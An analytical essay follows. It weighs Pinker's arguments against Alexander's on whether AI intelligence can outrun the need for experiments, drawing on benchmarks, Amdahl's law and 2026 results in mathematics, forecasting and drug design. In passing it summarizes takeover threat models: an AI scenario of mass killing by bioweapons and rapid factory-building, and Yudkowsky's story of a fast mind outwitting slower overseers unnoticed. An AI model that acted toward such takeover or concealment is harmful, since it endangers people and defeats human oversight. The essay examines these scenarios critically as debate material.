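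In a February 2023 Harvard Gazette interview, quoted in *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI Feb 2023*, Pinker said AGI was incoherent in the same way as a "general machine". He expected we would probably always have devices that "exceed humans in some challenges and not in others". That was still true in November 2026, when Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. Mollick defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thought the model still fell well behind people in important areas, though simple errors were no longer the main problem.

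Alexander also quotes Pinker doubting in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially", and answers with a graph of progress since then. His rebuke is fair as far as the graph's direction goes, but "exponentially" is harder to judge because capability in general has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that going from IQ 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The same is true of indices that combine AI benchmarks, so a curve on such an index can't by itself show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

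Pinker wrote in July 2022 that self-driving cars seemed to be "years if not decades away" from surpassing human drivers. He would have expected it sooner, given the money at stake and how simple driving looks. Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already close to human safety in a carefully mapped city. Pinker's forecast is too vague to call right or wrong. His more interesting point was that the progress had come from engineering aimed at driving, not from an AI with a high IQ.

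### "GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3"

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs and audience selection more than truth. In the letter he repeated his complaint that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power.

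Alexander answered on 6 October that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. He wrote that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he expects GPT-9 to improve on GPT-6 and the models to eventually surpass humans. He added that the AIs best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

Pinker's long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November. It opens with a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker still calls intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins also asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?"

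The question hardly matters when comparing GPT-3 with GPT-6. It is hard to think of an intellectual task that GPT-3 does better, so GPT-6 comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. This is consistent with Pinker's view that intelligence is a mechanism, since one mechanism can outperform another at almost everything.

The question matters more for models of the same generation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, however, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about which model is more intelligent.

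Comparing models with people is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so it is difficult to put humans and AI on a single scale. Alexander's sequence could therefore pass people on most tasks and stay behind them on others for a long time. Alexander accepts that the sequence will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at or just below the human level. He is right that Pinker's account of gadgets supplies no such argument. But the lack of a known limit doesn't tell us when AI will pass us, or at which tasks.

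### A day's work at Epoch AI

To find out how benchmark scores carry over to real jobs, Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on these tasks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task.

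The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Pinker can fairly cite this against anyone who thinks topping the benchmarks makes a model a good researcher. It is weaker evidence for separate gadgets, because the same faults turned up across the research tasks, a pattern that a general weakness in judgement would also produce.

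*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI can have outstanding general ability and still fail at things people find obvious, or score very well on one kind of task without having broad ability. On that view, Epoch's result doesn't refute Alexander's claim that the models are becoming more intelligent overall, and a high benchmark score doesn't establish it.

The gap between the two leading models is harder to explain with a single scale. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's general index, but Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks and Fable 82%. Both still did far better than AI had when Epoch's Anson Ho earlier tried to hand over his own job to it, and it failed every task he tried.

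## How much can intelligence achieve without new information?

However well an AI reasons, it cannot know whether a new drug works until somebody gives the drug to patients. Pinker thinks this dependence on evidence rules out the sudden leap in power that many people fear. In *Possible Minds*, he argues that these people have confused AGI with Laplace's demon, which never has to run an experiment because it already knows the position and motion of every particle. A real system has to learn about the world "one domain at a time", and only as fast as events unfold.

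Pinker adds that understanding does not follow Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Faster chips speed up calculation, but people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality. Reading the whole internet wouldn't make a machine omniscient either, because "Big Data is still finite data, and the universe of knowledge is infinite".

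That is true, but it limits people at least as much as machines, and a finite set of data may contain answers nobody has worked out yet. Mateus Araújo, commenting on Aaronson's blog, gave special relativity as an example. Einstein built it on Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which Araújo dates to 1862, so a clever enough mind could have found it 43 years earlier. If Araújo is right, physicists had the data they needed throughout those decades but lacked the ideas.

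Other problems do require new facts. The physicist David Deutsch described one to Pinker on a podcast hosted by Joseph Walker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Someone in 1900 who wondered how the world would make enough electricity in 2000 would never have thought of the uranium atom, because physicists had barely begun to study it. However clever they were, they could not have designed a reactor from the physics of 1900. How much Pinker's argument limits AI depends on how many of the problems people care about require new facts, as this one did, rather than just better reasoning about known facts, as relativity did.

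### Chip factories and cancer cures

In the runaway scenario that Pinker rejects, an AI keeps redesigning itself. His article in Popular Science quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagined an AI that designs a faster chip in an instant and then has to manufacture it. Chip factories need huge amounts of energy, materials from all over the world, and sealed rooms with airlocks and filters. Somebody has to build all this before the AI gets any faster. On Walker's podcast, Deutsch similarly called the runaway one of the least plausible parts of the story, because improving hardware requires experiments, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks.

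Naam's objection applies to hardware, but an AI could also improve the programs that run on the chips it already has. Those improvements would need testing too, though the tests can run on a computer without waiting for a new factory. Some takeover forecasts also allow time to build factories. In the scenario that opens Pinker's November 2026 essay, the AI first spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Naam gives a good reason to doubt that three months would be enough.

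In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Pinker said he was puzzled by talk of an AI that could cure cancer. The successful systems of the time learned from examples, so he reasoned that engineers would have to train one on "60 million other diseases and their cures" and let it extract the pattern. No such dataset exists for diseases, or for Middle Eastern conflicts and their correct solutions.

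In the same conversation, Russell explained why a learner might not need so many examples. A child who sees one crude drawing of a giraffe can recognise giraffes for life, because she already knows enough about objects and animals to attend to the long neck and ignore the background. Russell said that nobody can learn reliably from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge, which he thought deep learning systems lacked. Pinker's remark is therefore a strong objection to curing cancer by matching patterns in past cures, but doctors have cured diseases by finding their causes, without a training set of past cures.

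Finding the causes of cancer still takes data that nobody has. Structural biologists produced the data used to train AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that no equivalent "Cancer Data Bank" exists and that researchers would have to produce the data at the pace of natural ageing. AI is most useful for problems about single molecules, which are also the furthest removed from the disease in a patient's body. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does.

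### A thousand times faster

Another of Pinker's arguments would apply even if scientists had all the facts they needed. When Aaronson proposed running a simulated Einstein at a thousand times normal speed, Pinker replied on Aaronson's blog that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, and that the search for a true one would therefore last so long that thinking a thousand times faster would save only "a rounding error".

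Suppose a theory is a string of letters, and a computer looks for the right one by trying every string, shortest first. Each extra letter multiplies the number of strings by 26. At a million strings a second, the computer can try every string of up to nine letters in a year. A computer a thousand times faster can try every string of up to eleven. The speed-up adds about ten bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings and 1,000 is about 2^10. A theory 100 bits long, or about 21 letters, would take the slower computer 40 quadrillion years and the faster one 40 trillion, which is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

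Pinker's wording is still wrong if taken literally. John Lawrence Aspden, another of Aaronson's commenters, pointed out that the search would run a thousand times faster, so a thousand-year search would take one year. The only thing the speed-up barely changes is how complex a theory the computer can reach.

Aaronson complained of a "switcheroo". His simulated Einstein already has the real Einstein's talent for finding short cuts through the space of theories before anyone speeds him up. Aaronson allowed that Einstein might not have come up with much more in a thousand years at his peak than he did in life, but called that a radical position that nobody should take as the default.

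The exponential argument works only against blind search. Pinker himself wrote that scientific progress depends on exploring the tiny part of the space of theories where true ones are likely to lie, and that this takes quality of intelligence as well as speed. Aaronson's Einstein has both quality and speed. Ernest Davis made a better case for Pinker by imagining a thousandfold speedup of a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution. Davis expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He thought a faster Einstein might have written his great papers of 1905 within a day and reached general relativity within a week, but he doubted anyone could say how much more would have followed.

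Pinker also argued that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials would take as long as ever, so science as a whole would not go a thousand times faster. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If thinking makes up a fraction *p* of a project, and an AI does the thinking *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

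times faster. Take a project that needs two years of thinking and eight years of experiments, so that *p* is 0.2, and let *s* be 1,000. The last row of the table shows a project that consists entirely of thinking.

| Project | Thinking | Experiments | Total | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 18 hours | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
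| The same, with half the experiments | 18 hours | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |
| All thinking, 1,000 times faster | 3.7 days | none | 3.7 days | 1,000 |

Because the experiments take eight years, even infinitely fast thinking could speed up the project by a factor of at most 1.25. To finish in one year, the AI would have to do without seven-eighths of the experimental work.

In 2023 the commentator Richard Hanania wrote about diminishing returns to intelligence and discussed the subject with Pinker by email. Hanania suggested that long arguments over g, and bad objections to it, had primed people to picture intelligence as one linear scale running across species and on to machines. The project in the table shows how returns can diminish. Thinking ten times faster makes the project 1.22 times faster overall, and a further hundredfold increase in thinking speed raises that only to 1.25. The computer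 scientist Boaz Barak similarly noted on Aaronson's blog that making an AI model ten times bigger usually makes it somewhat better, but not ten times better.

But halving the experiments did far more for the project than any increase in speed, and choosing experiments well also takes intelligence.

### Twenty questions and a falling apple

Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of a million compounds works. If she tests them one at a time, she will need about 500,000 tests on average. If she can mix half of them together and test the mixture, a single test rules out half a million compounds. The next rules out a quarter of a million. Because 2^20 is just over a million, she has the answer after 20 tests, so asking better questions cuts the number of tests about 25,000-fold.

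She can also run all 20 tests at the same time. To do this, she numbers the compounds in binary, using 20 digits, and makes one mixture for each digit from all the compounds that have a 1 in that place. The 20 results give the digits of the working compound's number. If each test takes a month, this cuts the wait from 20 months to one.

No intelligence could guarantee success with fewer than 20 tests, since 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 compounds. It could use fewer only by starting with a shorter list. If existing knowledge of chemistry narrows the million compounds to a thousand, ten tests are enough. A working chemist would need more, because real compounds may interfere with one another in a mixture and real tests sometimes give wrong results.

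Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, took this kind of reasoning much further in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, in which humans stand for a fast AI and aliens stand for us. The aliens contact Earth by making stars brighten and dim, one bit a second. The first picture contains about four million bits, and the next arrives ten years later. With an average IQ of 140 and years to think between pictures, the humans work out the physics of the aliens' world from very little data, learn how the aliens think, and defeat them before the aliens notice anything wrong.

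Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a given amount of data can reveal, but he thinks it is far above what people have achieved. Twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility from a million, so four million bits could in principle reveal a great deal. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

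titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, replied that most of those bits repeat one another. The first few frames may show that the apple is an object and that it is accelerating, but the 21st frame adds very little to the first 20. Nor would the video reveal what causes the fall. In Newton's theory two apples attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. A video of two apples falling side by side even looks like evidence against the theory, because they don't move towards each other. Henry Cavendish managed to measure gravity between objects in a laboratory by building a special balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shielding it from draughts. Physicists tested general relativity with precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight during a solar eclipse.

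titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would think relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky claimed less than that, since he allowed that Newton's theory might rank higher. But a machine that merely has the right theory somewhere on a long list still needs evidence to pick it out. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also goes through every hypothesis a computer could express, as AIXI does, and no real machine has the computing power for that. Pinker's exponential argument is a good reply to this version of superintelligence, though it failed against the simulated Einstein. Yudkowsky's more modest claim survives, because people do leave much of the information in their data unused. titotal agrees that an AI given the same experiments as human physicists could work out the laws of physics much faster than they did.

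### Four results from 2026

Mathematicians can settle a problem without new observations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

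The number of possible proofs also grows exponentially with their length, so nobody could have found this one by trying them all. Like Aaronson's Einstein, Alpöge and Claude must have searched very selectively. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The data they needed already existed as earlier mathematics, and more and better thinking solved a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. Pinker's claim that we gain knowledge by testing explanations against reality does not cover this case.

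Hurricane forecasters need new measurements, but they can also get more out of old ones. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the model had predicted storms' paths more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Models of this kind learn from records of past weather, so the improvement supports Yudkowsky's view that old data can contain more than people have extracted. The gain was about one day, though, and every forecast still depends on fresh readings of the atmosphere.

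Protein designers have to test their designs in the laboratory to find out whether they work. A chain of 100 amino acids can take 20^100 forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so blind search is hopeless here too. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that proteins based on its general-purpose model's designs showed signs of binding across five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. UA.News (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* that about 11% of the designs bound their targets. If each design had an independent 11% chance, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound its target. The AI has made the experiments fewer and more productive, which is the improvement in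 the third row of the table. But most of the designs failed, and a protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine.

Testing in patients is the slowest part of developing a drug. Insilico Medicine (September 2026) announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is the large trial that normally comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Designing the drug instantly would not have shortened that wait, because doctors have to see what happens to patients over time. A better AI could still save years elsewhere by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail.

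These results fit Pinker's argument well in medicine and badly in mathematics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) describe a related contrast, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities. Pinker's argument is about how fast a machine can find things out, whereas theirs would apply even to a machine that already had the answers. For example, a hospital with a proven treatment may still have to retrain staff and find the money before any patient benefits.
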